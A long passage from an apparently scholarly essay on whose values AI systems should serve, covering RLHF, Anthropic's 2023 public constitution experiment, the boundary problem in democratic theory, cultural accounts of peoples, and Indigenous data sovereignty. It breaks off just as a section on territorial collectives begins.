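# Who Counts as the Collective Whose Values AI Systems Should Serve

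## Value targets, collectives and the right to self-determination

The makers of AI chatbots and agents have to decide which requests a system should refuse, what it tells people about a disputed border, and whose instruction it follows when two conflict. A system's value target is the set of values, norms or principles that its developer trains or instructs it to follow. People usually describe the right value target by referring to a group, as when they want AI to respect "human values", "our values" or "what the public wants". The unit is the collective whose members' values are to set a value target.

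An AI system may behave differently depending on which collective's values it serves. Suppose a company in San Francisco sells a chatbot to a hospital in Lagos. Its answers about abortion, or about what grown children owe their parents, could follow the values of Californians, Americans, Nigerians, Yoruba speakers, the hospital's staff, everyone the answers affect, or humanity at large. These groups will probably disagree. Political philosophers and international lawyers have long argued over a similar question, namely which groups have a right to run their own affairs and who belongs to them. Their answers suggest collectives whose values an AI system might serve, but it takes further argument to show that reasoning about nations and states also applies to software.

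### How a language model gets a value target

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and the model absorbs the patterns of that writing. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, likens this text to the precedents that constrain a judge. The people who shape the model at this step are those who wrote the text. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collective Constitutional AI* that these writers have no meaningful way to take part in deciding what the resulting system does.

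Human ratings come next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call arguably the most common approach to alignment, raters compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a second model that gives any response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. A common statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, makes a rater's choice between responses A and B depend only on the gap between their scores:

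P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A. The reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(70/30), about 0.85 in A's favour, and training pushes the language model towards A for every user, including those who agree with the other 30. If the developer recruits raters elsewhere, the gap may shrink or change sign. The make-up of the rating pool often depends more on the labour market than on any theory of who should decide.

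A developer can also write the values down. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, does this in a method it calls Constitutional AI. For each prompt, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a written principle, and these choices replace the human raters' choices used in RLHF. The population whose values count is then the people who wrote the principles and the people who wrote the sources they borrowed from. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the practices of trust-and-safety teams and principles proposed by other organisations.

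The last layer is added at deployment, when a business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions and users add their own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Most of the rules are defaults that a developer or user can override. For example, a user can have the model mock him despite a default policy against abuse. Neither developers nor users can override a smaller set of hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. Developers and users therefore set part of the value target, within limits set by OpenAI.

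### A constitution from one public

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to ask about a thousand Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. The team recorded its judgment calls in unusual detail, so the experiment is useful for studying how a team decides who "the public" is.

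A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which its tools did not track. Huang and colleagues accepted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because participants in pilot runs without this screen had submitted confused and irrelevant statements. They judged that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But by the same figure, a large minority of American adults had no chance of passing, and those adults may well want different things from AI than people who follow the news about it.

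Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The team supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing principles, and required each person to vote 30 times before adding one. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then applied criteria that the two organisations had set beforehand and cut the list to 275 statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and anything irrelevant or technically infeasible.

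To choose among these the team did not count heads. It placed the participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they had voted, and a clustering algorithm split them into two opinion groups. Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus", the product across groups of the estimated chance that a random member agrees:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

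Because the formula multiplies the groups' agreement rates, low support in one group can exclude a statement. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree, the score is 0.38. About 65% of participants in the raw data were in group A, so roughly 76% of everyone would favour that statement, and it would easily pass a majority vote. The team wanted this protection against what it called the tyranny of the majority. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring public statements until it also had 95, which put the threshold at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss. Since the median score was 0.70, more than half of the moderated statements fell short.

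After merging similar statements, the team had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own document, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half of the concepts overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often prohibited bad behaviour. Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists two statements that were excluded because they lacked agreement across the groups. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Political communities differ on this question, and the filter removed both positions. The finished constitution also didn't rank its principles,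 so the model had to make such trade-offs itself.

The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and arithmetic (85.6% and 85.2%). The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, a difference that Anthropic called clear but small. The team had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, so the evidence that a public steered a model's behaviour is indirect. For example, the model with the public constitution was more likely to explain why the moon landing was real.

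Huang and colleagues chose a representative US sample as a reasonable and manageable first step, partly because several team members lived in the United States and knew it well. They had also considered recruiting through social media advertisements, through their own networks, or by starting with groups such as Black in AI and expanding outward. They say the result is unlikely to reflect other publics, and they avoid claiming that it expresses the will of the American public.

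Still, the choice of country settled a lot before anyone voted. Only Americans' votes counted toward the threshold for a statement. The opinion groups also came from those votes, so "consensus across groups" meant consensus across the divisions among Americans. People with an outlook common in Indonesia but rare in Ohio could not form their own group, so they lacked the near-veto that the formula gives each group. Participants could propose almost anything about the chatbot, but they could not enlarge the electorate by voting on Polis.

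### Who writes the documents now

Three years later, company staff still write the leading value documents, and outsiders advise. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is Anthropic's current text, which the company published on 21 January 2026 and treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Its lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and the byline also lists three other people, "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors. *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that more than a dozen outside reviewers commented, including law lecturers, a California judge and a Vatican official. One of the reviewers, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic has been open that the text is not a constitution in the lawyer's sense of one "flowing from the governed". Asked who should get a say, Askell said in W Magazine's *Can AI Have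 a Moral Compass?* that she hopes to include as many groups as possible, starting with the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States and then moving on to other countries.

The text also distinguishes Claude's "principals" from other people, whose interests Claude should consider but who have no authority to instruct it. Principals are those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, such as the businesses that build on it (operators) and the people who use it. If a hospital clerk pastes a patient's file into Claude, for example, Claude should take care not to harm the patient, but she has no say in what it does.

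OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and has revised it since 2024. Anyone at the company may comment or propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback comes in through forms, criticism and what OpenAI describes as deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs. In an earlier post on a revision of the Spec, OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It reasons that if models decided which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, the company would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. This argument has some merit, but OpenAI already does a fair amount of adjudication when it ranks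 instructions and sets hard rules. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published what it calls a humanist AI code of conduct, which, unlike Anthropic's text, rejects the idea of AI welfare.

### Who decides, how, and about what

Calls for "democratic" AI tend to conflate three questions: who is entitled to decide, how to combine their views, and which matters they may decide. The 2023 experiment answered all three, at different points and with different degrees of thought. Recruitment and screening determined who could decide, group-aware consensus combined their views, and the moderators set the scope. For instance, the moderators removed one statement that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI and another that would have had the AI report illegal activity. Neither proposal was frivolous, but the moderators had decided that such matters lay outside what a model's constitution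 could cover.

Any of these answers can change while the others stay the same. The same thousand Americans voting by simple majority would have produced a different constitution, and a world sample using the original formula would have produced another. A good answer to one question also does not make up for a bad answer to another. Huang and colleagues defend their process as fair partly because every participant had an equal ability to speak and vote, but equality among participants does not show that the right people took part. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's proposal to align AI with principles that people widely hold to be fair has the same gap until someone specifies how widely and among whom. The answers do affect each other, because a new sample brings new opinion groups and with them new vetoes. But the question of who is entitled to a say comes first, because a rule for combining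 views can be applied only once it is settled whose views to combine.

### The right of peoples to self-determination

International law has an answer of sorts to the question of entitlement. Collective self-determination is a group's control over its own common affairs, free from outside rule. The idea spread with nineteenth-century nationalism, and US President Woodrow Wilson made it a slogan of the peace settlement after the First World War. The United Nations Charter of 1945 made respect for the "self-determination of peoples" a basis of friendly relations between nations. In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two human rights treaties, known as covenants, one covering civil and political rights and the other covering economic, social and cultural rights. Under Article 1, which is identical in both treaties, all peoples have the right of self-determination, by which they freely determine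 their political status and pursue their economic, social and cultural development.

None of these texts defines a people or says how a people should reach its decision. In the law and the related philosophy, a people is a group held to have the right of collective self-determination, but what makes a group a people remains disputed. In the decades after 1945, states applied the right mainly to colonies and accepted colonial borders, which let them avoid both questions for a while.

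After Quebec voters narrowly rejected sovereignty in a 1995 referendum, Canada's federal government asked the Supreme Court whether the province could lawfully secede on its own. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Court distinguished two forms of self-determination. Internal self-determination is a people's pursuit of its political, economic, social and cultural development within an existing state, through means such as representation, language rights and autonomy. External self-determination is a people's choice of its international status, which in its most drastic form means unilateral secession. The Court held that peoples normally exercise the right internally. It said that a right to secede arises for colonies and for peoples under foreign subjugation. It might also arise for a people whose state denies it any meaningful access to government, but the Court did not decide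 that point. Quebecers had ample access to government, so they had no such right, and the Court did not need to decide whether they are a people. It noted only that much of Quebec's population shares a language and culture, as do other groups in Quebec and in Canada.

The distinction has a rough counterpart in AI. A group might want a say in how a shared model behaves towards its members, or it might want its own models. Governments that want their own speak of sovereign AI, meaning models or infrastructure that a state builds or controls to avoid depending on foreign providers. If the Canadian reasoning applied to AI, a group with a real say in the shared model would have a weaker claim to a separate one.

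### The boundary problem

The British lawyer Ivor Jennings thought it absurd to let a group vote on who belongs to it. In *The Approach to Self-Government* (1956) he wrote that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". In 1983 the political scientist Frederick Whelan named this difficulty the boundary problem and argued that democratic theory alone cannot solve it. The argument is as follows, where *demos* means the set of people entitled to take part in a collective decision.

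1. A decision is democratic only if a demos makes it.
2. Before a demos can decide anything, such as an AI system's value target, its membership must be settled. Call this demos D1.
3. If the choice of D1 is to be democratic as well, then by step 1 some demos must make that choice. Call it D2.
4. Either D2 has the same members as D1 or it has different ones.
5. If it has the same members, D1 has certified itself. The people whom it leaves out had no vote on leaving them out, and a rival group could certify itself in the same way.
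6. If it has different members, someone must first have chosen D2, and step 3 applies to that choice in turn.
7. So the series either never ends or ends with a demos that nobody chose democratically.

Danzig in 1919 shows how much the choice of collective can matter. About nine in ten of the city's inhabitants were German, while the surrounding countryside was overwhelmingly Polish. A vote among the townspeople and a vote across a wide enough part of the region could have put the city in different states, and no ballot could have settled which vote to hold. The victorious powers made it a free city, which pleased neither side. In the Anthropic experiment, the stakes were far lower and the regress of deciding who decides ended sooner, with a team that discussed which public to ask. Nobody outside that discussion had chosen the people in it.

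Some choices of demos are better than others. A demos can later correct its own membership, as New Zealand's all-male parliament did when it gave women the vote in 1893. But those who pressed for that change needed a reason why women belonged in the electorate, and a majority among men could not provide one. Likewise, anyone who proposes a collective as a value target has to defend that choice on some ground other than a vote by that collective.

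There are five main candidates for the collective whose values an AI system should serve. The cultural account defines it as a group with a shared culture or national identity, wherever its members live. The territorial account defines it as everyone who lives in a region under common institutions, whatever their culture. A third account defines it as people who choose to govern themselves together. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which for a widely used AI system could include people in most countries. Finally, some hold that only humanity as a whole qualifies.

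## Peoples defined by a shared culture

The cultural account defines a people by shared culture, regardless of borders. On this account, a Sámi reindeer herder in northern Norway belongs to the same people as Sámi families in Sweden and Finland, while most residents of Oslo belong to a different one. An AI developer who accepted this account would consider a user's culture before her country.

### Nations, ethnic groups and encompassing groups

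An ethnic group shares a culture and usually a belief in common ancestry. A nation also has political ambitions. In 1988 the political philosopher David Miller defined nationality as a set of shared beliefs: that the members belong together, that their association has a long history and will continue, that they differ from their neighbours, that they owe the community loyalty, and that it should have some political autonomy. Miller would call a group without political aspirations an ethnic group, so by his definition Catalans are a nation and Italian Americans are not. Perry (2014), in *Autonomy, Culture and Nationality in Will Kymlicka’s Liberal Multiculturalism*, objects that no group has ever held all these beliefs unanimously.

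The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka uses a more demanding notion, the societal culture, which has common institutions and usually a territory and a language. It offers its members "meaningful ways of life across the full range of human activities" (quoted in Perry). Kymlicka values it as a "context of choice", because a person can choose to become a herder, a nun or a trade unionist only if her culture offers these lives and makes sense of them. Perry finds a dilemma in the definition. If a societal culture must already have its own institutions, then minorities whose institutions a state has suppressed don't have one, though they need protection most. If the potential for institutions is enough, it is hard to see why many religions would not qualify.

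Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, cast the net wider. They compared nations with groups that plainly have no right to self-rule, such as readers of fiction and supporters of Tottenham's football club, and arrived at six characteristics:

1. The group has a common culture that covers many important areas of life, such as language, work, family and ceremony.
2. People who grow up among its members absorb the culture, which shapes their tastes and the options open to them.
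3. Membership depends partly on recognition by other members.
4. Membership is one of the main facts by which others identify a person, and so it matters to how she sees herself.
5. People belong without having to achieve anything. Being a good Irishman takes effort, but being an Irishman does not.
6. The group is too large for everyone to know everyone, so members recognise one another by symbols, manners and other general signs.

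A group with all six characteristics is an encompassing group. Margalit and Raz concede that some religious groups, racial groups and social classes may qualify, and that social classes clearly have no right to self-determination. Having all six therefore makes a group only a candidate for that right, and a further argument is needed to show that the group has it. The users of a popular chatbot would not be candidates, because they share little besides the product.

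### From well-being to self-government

Margalit and Raz hold that a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals. Their argument has six steps.

1. A person's well-being depends on success in worthwhile pursuits and relationships, and she learns from her culture what these are and how to take part in them.
2. Most people get that culture from an encompassing group. When it decays, or when others persecute the group, its members have fewer and worse options.
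3. Members' self-respect depends partly on how others regard the group. They need to be able to take part in its culture in public without meeting ridicule.
4. Under some conditions a group can secure its prosperity and dignity only by governing itself. Persecution often creates these conditions, but a majority's neglect or ignorance can be enough.
5. Members are best placed to judge whether the conditions hold. An impartial international tribunal would be better, but there is none with reliable powers of enforcement.
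6. A group that forms a substantial majority in a territory should therefore have the right to decide whether the territory becomes independent.

Margalit and Raz treat self-government only as a means, so the case for it weakens or disappears if independence would bring economic decline or help a vicious group repress people. But the right gives the decision to the group, and that decision binds others even when it is a mistake. In return, Margalit and Raz require that an overwhelming majority want independence, because the step is hard to reverse. The group must be acting to protect its culture and self-respect, so a province like Katanga in the Congo would not qualify if it seceded to keep its uranium. The group must also be likely to respect the basic rights of everyone in the territory, and someone must act to limit serious damage to other countries.

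Other defenders of self-government go further and argue that it is valuable in itself, because membership is part of who people are, people need to express it in public, and politics is an essential part of public life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* attributes this argument to Margalit and Raz, but they set it out in order to reject it. Margalit and Raz agree that people need to express their culture publicly and that politics should be open to them as one way to do so. But people can do that in a state that several nations share, as a Scot does when campaigning for Scottish causes in the British parliament.

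### What compatriots owe and share

Miller starts from what compatriots owe one another. His 1995 book *On Nationality* argues that national identity can properly be part of a person's identity, that nations are ethical communities whose members have special duties to each other, and that nations have a good claim to political self-determination. Liberal nationalists, including Miller, often add that a shared identity helps citizens trust one another enough to sustain democracy and pay for a welfare state. The evidence for this is mixed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

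Special duties to compatriots could change what an AI system does. In the encyclopedia's example of a pandemic with scarce vaccine, an impartial planner would give the first doses to the most vulnerable people anywhere, while a planner who put compatriots first would vaccinate every national at serious risk before sending any doses abroad. A health ministry's planning system with a national value target would presumably put compatriots first. Margalit and Raz's argument does not support that priority, because it concerns a group's control over its own affairs.

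In *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, Maguire (2024) argues that the relationship between co-nationals can be valuable in itself, as friendship is. Co-nationals have together produced goods that help people flourish, such as a secure source of self-respect and projects that span generations. They also tend to value the relationship for more than its usefulness. Maguire thinks that anyone who accepts the intrinsic value of friendship and family therefore has to explain why nationality is different. Sustaining such a relationship is a collective achievement, and respecting an achievement sometimes means letting people run their own affairs. Maguire imagines a gifted conductor who praises her brass band but never lets the players choose the music. Although she does them a lot of good, she wrongs them because they have earned a say.

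From this Maguire concludes that a nation able to govern itself has a presumptive claim against any outside interference in its collective affairs, and that only wrongful harm defeats the claim. The disagreement with Margalit and Raz would matter for AI. Suppose a foreign company releases a chatbot that speaks excellent Māori and handles Māori customs with care, but the company consulted no Māori people. Margalit and Raz would have little objection unless Māori people felt belittled by it. On Maguire's account, the company may have wronged them however good the product is. That conclusion depends on treating the chatbot as interference, which seems a stretch while people can ignore it, but less of one once schools and public offices depend on it. The analogy with the band is also imperfect, because the players earned their standing by playing well, while most members of a nation were born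 into it.

### Nationalism without a state

Chaim Gans, an Israeli legal philosopher, distinguishes two forms of nationalism. Cultural nationalists hold that people with a common history and culture have a morally significant interest in keeping to that culture and sustaining it across generations. They think political institutions should protect the culture, though autonomy within a larger state may be enough. Statist nationalists argue instead that a state can achieve democracy, welfare and distributive justice only if its citizens share a national culture. Gans's *National Self-Determination: A Sub- and Inter-State Conception* proposes that every national group should have a package of privileges in its homeland, normally inside an existing state, and that self-determination should not mean statehood.

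Only cultural nationalism would treat a stateless group as a collective with its own values for AI to serve. A statist nationalist in Ankara would want one model for all Turkish citizens and would see a Kurdish one as a threat to the common culture. *National self-determination: Political, not cultural* (1996) argues that groups who demand national self-determination are making a political claim, which cultural autonomy doesn't satisfy. If so, a well-tuned Kurdish chatbot would not address the main Kurdish grievance, though it could still be worth having.

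### One value target per culture

Suppose a Sámi child asks a chatbot why her grandmother tells her not to whistle at the northern lights. The chatbot could explain the custom with respect, dismiss it as superstition or invent an origin for it. Many such answers would affect how children see their culture, and Sámi people can judge them better than a developer in California. By Margalit and Raz's reasoning, Sámi people therefore have a claim to set the value target for such matters. That target would apply across borders, so a child in Stockholm and her cousin in Tromsø could get the same answer.

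Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, argues that equal treatment of individual citizens is not enough to protect national minorities, groups that had functioning societies on their own territory before a larger state incorporated them, such as the Sámi in Norway. A government can settle outsiders on a minority's land until they outnumber it, redraw the boundaries of its province, or conduct public business only in the majority's language, all without violating any individual's civil rights. An AI developer could do a milder version of this by accident. For example, a chatbot that treats every Sámi user fairly and courteously but is fluent only in Norwegian gives each of them another reason to stop using Sámi.

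Some of Margalit and Raz's conditions carry over to AI more easily than others. They require a group to be a majority in its territory because a new state governs everyone who lives there and may create a new minority problem. That reason does not apply to a value target that covers only the users who choose it, so even a group that is a majority nowhere could have its own. The majority condition still matters when a hospital uses a system to rank all its patients, including those who did not choose it. The condition about damage to outsiders applies in every case, so no culture has a right to a chatbot that helps people make bombs.

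A developer would still have to find out which culture a user belongs to. Language is a poor guide, since many Sámi people grew up speaking only Norwegian, Swedish, Finnish or Russian, partly because governments wanted them to. Guessing from names or writing style would be ethnic profiling. Asking the user is better, but anyone can claim membership. In Margalit and Raz's account, other members must also recognise it.

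### A people in four states

Perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 Sámi people live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and north-western Russia. Even in Norway, where most live, they make up only about 1% of the population. If Norway repeated Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 adults, about ten participants would be Sámi. That would be too few to form an opinion group with a near-veto, and the other three countries would have even fewer. A joint Sámi process would give them control that four national processes would not. It could build on the elected Sámi parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland, which already cooperate. But "one value target per culture" doesn't specify how finely to divide cultures. Sámi people speak about nine languages, a few of which have only hundreds of speakers, and a herding family may want different things from a fishing family on the coast.

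The Kurds are a harder case because, although they are one people with a claim to decide together on the cultural account, no body could approve a value target on behalf of all of them. Thirty million or more live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. They speak several varieties of Kurdish and write them in different scripts, mostly Latin in Turkey and Arabic-based in Iraq and Iran. The autonomous Kurdish government in Iraq has the strongest institutions, but it answers only to voters in its own region, and the two parties that dominate it fought a civil war in the 1990s. The governments of those four countries would probably object as well. For many Kurds, whether a chatbot calls the area around Diyarbakır "Kurdistan" is a cultural matter, but for the Turkish state it is a question of territorial integrity.

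### Indigenous peoples' claims over data and models

In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it and later changed their positions. Article 3 gives Indigenous peoples the right of self-determination set out in the 1966 covenants. Article 36 gives peoples divided by borders a right to cooperate across them, which would support a joint Sámi project. Article 46 rules out using the Declaration to justify breaking up a state.

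Holder's *Self-determination as a basic human right* defends the draft UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for treating self-determination as a basic right. A basic right holds whether or not it helps to secure some other right, while a derivative right depends on its usefulness. For instance, a defendant has no claim to an interpreter if she can get a fair hearing without one. By this standard, Margalit and Raz defend self-determination as a derivative right. A company that proved its model served an Indigenous people well would go a long way towards answering Margalit and Raz, but not Holder, because a basic right doesn't depend on how well the people are served without it.

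Researchers and Indigenous advocates have extended the Declaration's principle to data. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), a study of technology and the crisis of missing and murdered Indigenous people, asks researchers to consult tribal nations on how to collect data and to leave communities in charge of keeping it. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) describes two sets of principles that make this demand more specific. OCAP, from the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, stands for the ownership, control, access and possession that communities must have over data about their peoples. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and emphasises collective well-being over individual data rights.

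Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put such principles into practice. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences, and in ten days some 2,500 people gave it about 300 hours of speech. It used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition system. It has declined to hand the data to large technology companies, and it licenses the data on the condition that Māori people benefit. But the licence covers only Te Hiku's own recordings. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose training data included more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the web, and Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori people for permission.

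A community that controls its data has only partial control over which values an AI system serves. Withholding recordings can make it harder for a developer to imitate the community's language, but it gives the community no say in what the model tells people about its customs, and those answers may get worse. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) lists scarce data among the problems AI systems have with Indigenous languages. In Hawaiian, models mistranslate *moʻolelo*, the community's stories and histories, and omit the ʻokina, the letter for a glottal stop. Without the ʻokina and the mark for a long vowel, *pāʻū* ("skirt") looks the same as *pau* ("finished").

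Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, advocates "sovereign AI", by which Tang means a repeatable process in which language communities own the data they curate and hold "alignment assemblies" to set limits on how AI may enter their communities. The assemblies set their agendas on Polis, the platform Anthropic used in 2023, and also hold face-to-face workshops. Tang says the whole record is used to fine-tune the model. An assembly of the Amis, one of Taiwan's 16 recognised Indigenous nations, might decide how a translation system should address an elder. Tang argues that people would experience a single foundation model for Taiwan's 20 national languages as one culture colonising the other 19, and prefers more than 150 small models that the people in each setting tune for themselves.

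Low-rank adapters make this affordable. An adapter leaves the original model's weights as they are and adds a small correction. If a layer has a square table W of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The community trains about 66,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the layer's 16.8 million. Tang compares adapters to Lego blocks and says that they free Indigenous nations from relying on a frontier lab's goodwill. Nations can do the tuning themselves if somebody has published the weights of a good base model. The tuned model would still depend partly on the base model's makers, because they chose its original training data and a small correction may not undo everything the model learned from that data.

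In Global Voices' *In Taiwan, Amis language digital activist Omah Canglah says* (2025), Canglah describes more mundane obstacles to building apps for practising pronunciation. The apps need a lot of audio, ideally from people of the same age as the users. His intended users are between 18 and 40, but most speakers are older. The language also lacks settled words for much of modern technology. The age gap would probably affect norms too, because a model that learns Amis manners from the available speakers will learn mostly those of older people.

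Companies have also adopted the vocabulary of sovereignty. NVIDIA, for example, labels its fine-tuned multilingual models "sovereign-ai". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that such language borrows from Indigenous claims to cultural preservation and can help uphold an extractive use of data workers. An article on Taiwan and Canada in the Canadian magazine Policy Options proposes a stricter standard, under which Indigenous communities lead in shaping digital policy rather than merely benefit from it. A foreign company's model that is fluent in Amis would not meet that standard if the Amis had no part in deciding how it behaves.

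### Mixed and changing cultures

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who prefers to define political communities by territory, objected in 1992 that people do not need a single culture to have meaningful choices. Someone can take her religion from one tradition, her politics from another and her music from several more. Perry similarly argues against Kymlicka that choices need a cultural context, but different choices can have different contexts. Seyla Benhabib goes further in *The Claims of Culture* (2002), arguing that cultures have no clear boundaries, that their members constantly dispute what they stand for, and that people who describe a culture as a unified whole are often outsiders or would-be leaders.

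Some ethnic categories thought to be ancient are recent. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) recounts how colonial administrators in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Indonesia inserted their own interpretations into translations of Javanese chronicles. People later internalised ethnic categories and stereotypes from official documents, and AI systems that learn from such texts could entrench them. Developers who ask a people for its authentic values may therefore get answers that partly repeat what colonial officials wrote about it.

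Defenders of the cultural account have decent replies. Kymlicka answered Waldron that borrowing from other cultures does not destroy a culture. A Sámi teenager who listens to Korean pop still needs Sámi schools and courts to live in her own language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that members of a nation may have only a family resemblance, with no trait that they all share but many that are more common inside the group than outside. Swedes can then be a nation even if a particular Swede has more in common with some Italian than with another Swede. Liberal nationalists also expect a national identity to change as members argue about it.

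These replies show that cultures exist, but not that each can have one value target. A family resemblance is hard to write as a list of rules, and whoever writes the list will turn common traits into required ones. Regular revision would help the list keep up with cultural change, but it would not help a woman with a Sámi mother and a Kurdish father, who belongs to two encompassing groups, as Margalit and Raz allow. She could load both adapters, but when they give conflicting answers about what she owes her parents, something outside both cultures has to settle the conflict.

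### Who speaks for a culture

Tang says that agency should rest with the Indigenous community rather than a top-down national commission. But in Taiwan the state decides which communities count. According to the Melbourne Asia Review, the Republic of China kept the Japanese colonial government's tribal classifications after 1945 and continued to deny Indigenous status to the Pingpu, lowland peoples whom officials regarded as assimilated. Taiwan's Constitutional Court did not rule against their exclusion until 2022. A programme that gave a model to each of the 16 recognised nations would have left out the Pingpu. Tang also includes cities, and reports that assemblies in Taipei and Tainan produced different constitutions in 2023. A city's residents need not share a culture, so the scheme does not define communities by shared culture alone.

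Letting a people define its own membership does not end disputes over who belongs. In 2015 Finland's Supreme Administrative Court added 93 people to the electoral roll of the Sámi Parliament, which had rejected them as not Sámi. The UN Human Rights Committee found in 2019 that Finland had violated Sámi rights by overriding the parliament's decision. But the applicants considered themselves Sámi, and a body they could not vote for had rejected them. The boundary problem also arises within cultures, and here it determined who could elect the most obvious body to approve a Sámi value target.

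### When a member wants what the group forbids

An internal minority consists of the people inside a unit who dissent from its prevailing values or are disadvantaged by them. In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that many cultures aim to control women, that much of this control happens at home where outsiders do not see it, and that a group's spokespeople are often older men. Group rights can then strengthen men's control over women. Margalit and Raz share some of this worry, and mention cultures that oppress women or racial minorities as a reason to doubt whether a group should judge its own case.

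Kymlicka separates two kinds of claim. An external protection shields a group from the decisions of the larger society, and an internal restriction limits the liberty of the group's own members. He thinks liberals can accept many claims to external protection but should reject internal restrictions on basic civil and political liberties. Both were at issue in a well-known American case. A 1939 rule of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico gave membership to the children of men who married outside the pueblo but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, who had married a Navajo man and raised her children on the pueblo, sued. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim. The ruling protected the pueblo from the federal courts but left in place a rule that disadvantaged its women.

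If such a community had its own AI system, the system's refusal to share ceremonial knowledge with an outside company would be an external protection. Refusing to help a woman in Martinez's position with a petition against the membership rule would be an internal restriction, which on Kymlicka's view the community has no right to build into the system. The same would go for refusing to explain divorce, contraception or how to leave the community.

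Other refusals both protect a culture from outside pressure and restrict its own members. A school's assistant that answers only in Amis protects the language against Mandarin but restricts pupils who would prefer Mandarin. In some Aboriginal Australian communities, certain stories are for men only or women only, and a system that follows this rule protects the stories from outsiders but also withholds them from half of the community. Some minority cultures may need such rules to survive, and applying Kymlicka's distinction would mean giving those rules up. He would have to reply that a culture has no claim to survive by limiting its members' basic liberties, and many members would agree with him.

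It is also unclear who should remove an internal restriction. Even when a minority's rule is unjust, Kymlicka does not conclude that the majority may impose a better one. He is also suspicious of majorities that condemn minorities for doing what the majority does itself. He gives the example of Western states, which restrict immigration to protect their own societies but call it illiberal when a minority wants to limit settlement in its homeland. A US developer would be open to the same charge of hypocrisy if it overrode an Indigenous community's rules in the name of freedom while keeping its own country's taboos as defaults.

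Holder treats disputes about internal minorities as questions of legitimacy and representation. This suggests a remedy that outsiders need not impose: a community's authority over a value target would depend on whether women, young people and dissenters had a real part in setting it. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* that cultural rights belong to individuals as well as groups, so the woman with the petition is exercising her own cultural right when she argues about what her culture should be. Fair representation will not protect her if most of the other women also want the rule, but she can still turn to another chatbot if she has access to one and knows that the first has refused her. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, whatever an operator's instructions,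 so that they can look elsewhere.

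## Residents of a territory under common institutions

Under the territorial account, a Sámi family in Oslo belongs to the same collective as its Norwegian and Pakistani neighbours, while its cousins in Stockholm belong to a different one. A woman with a Sámi mother and a Kurdish father is no harder to classify, because only her place of residence matters.

### Living side by side

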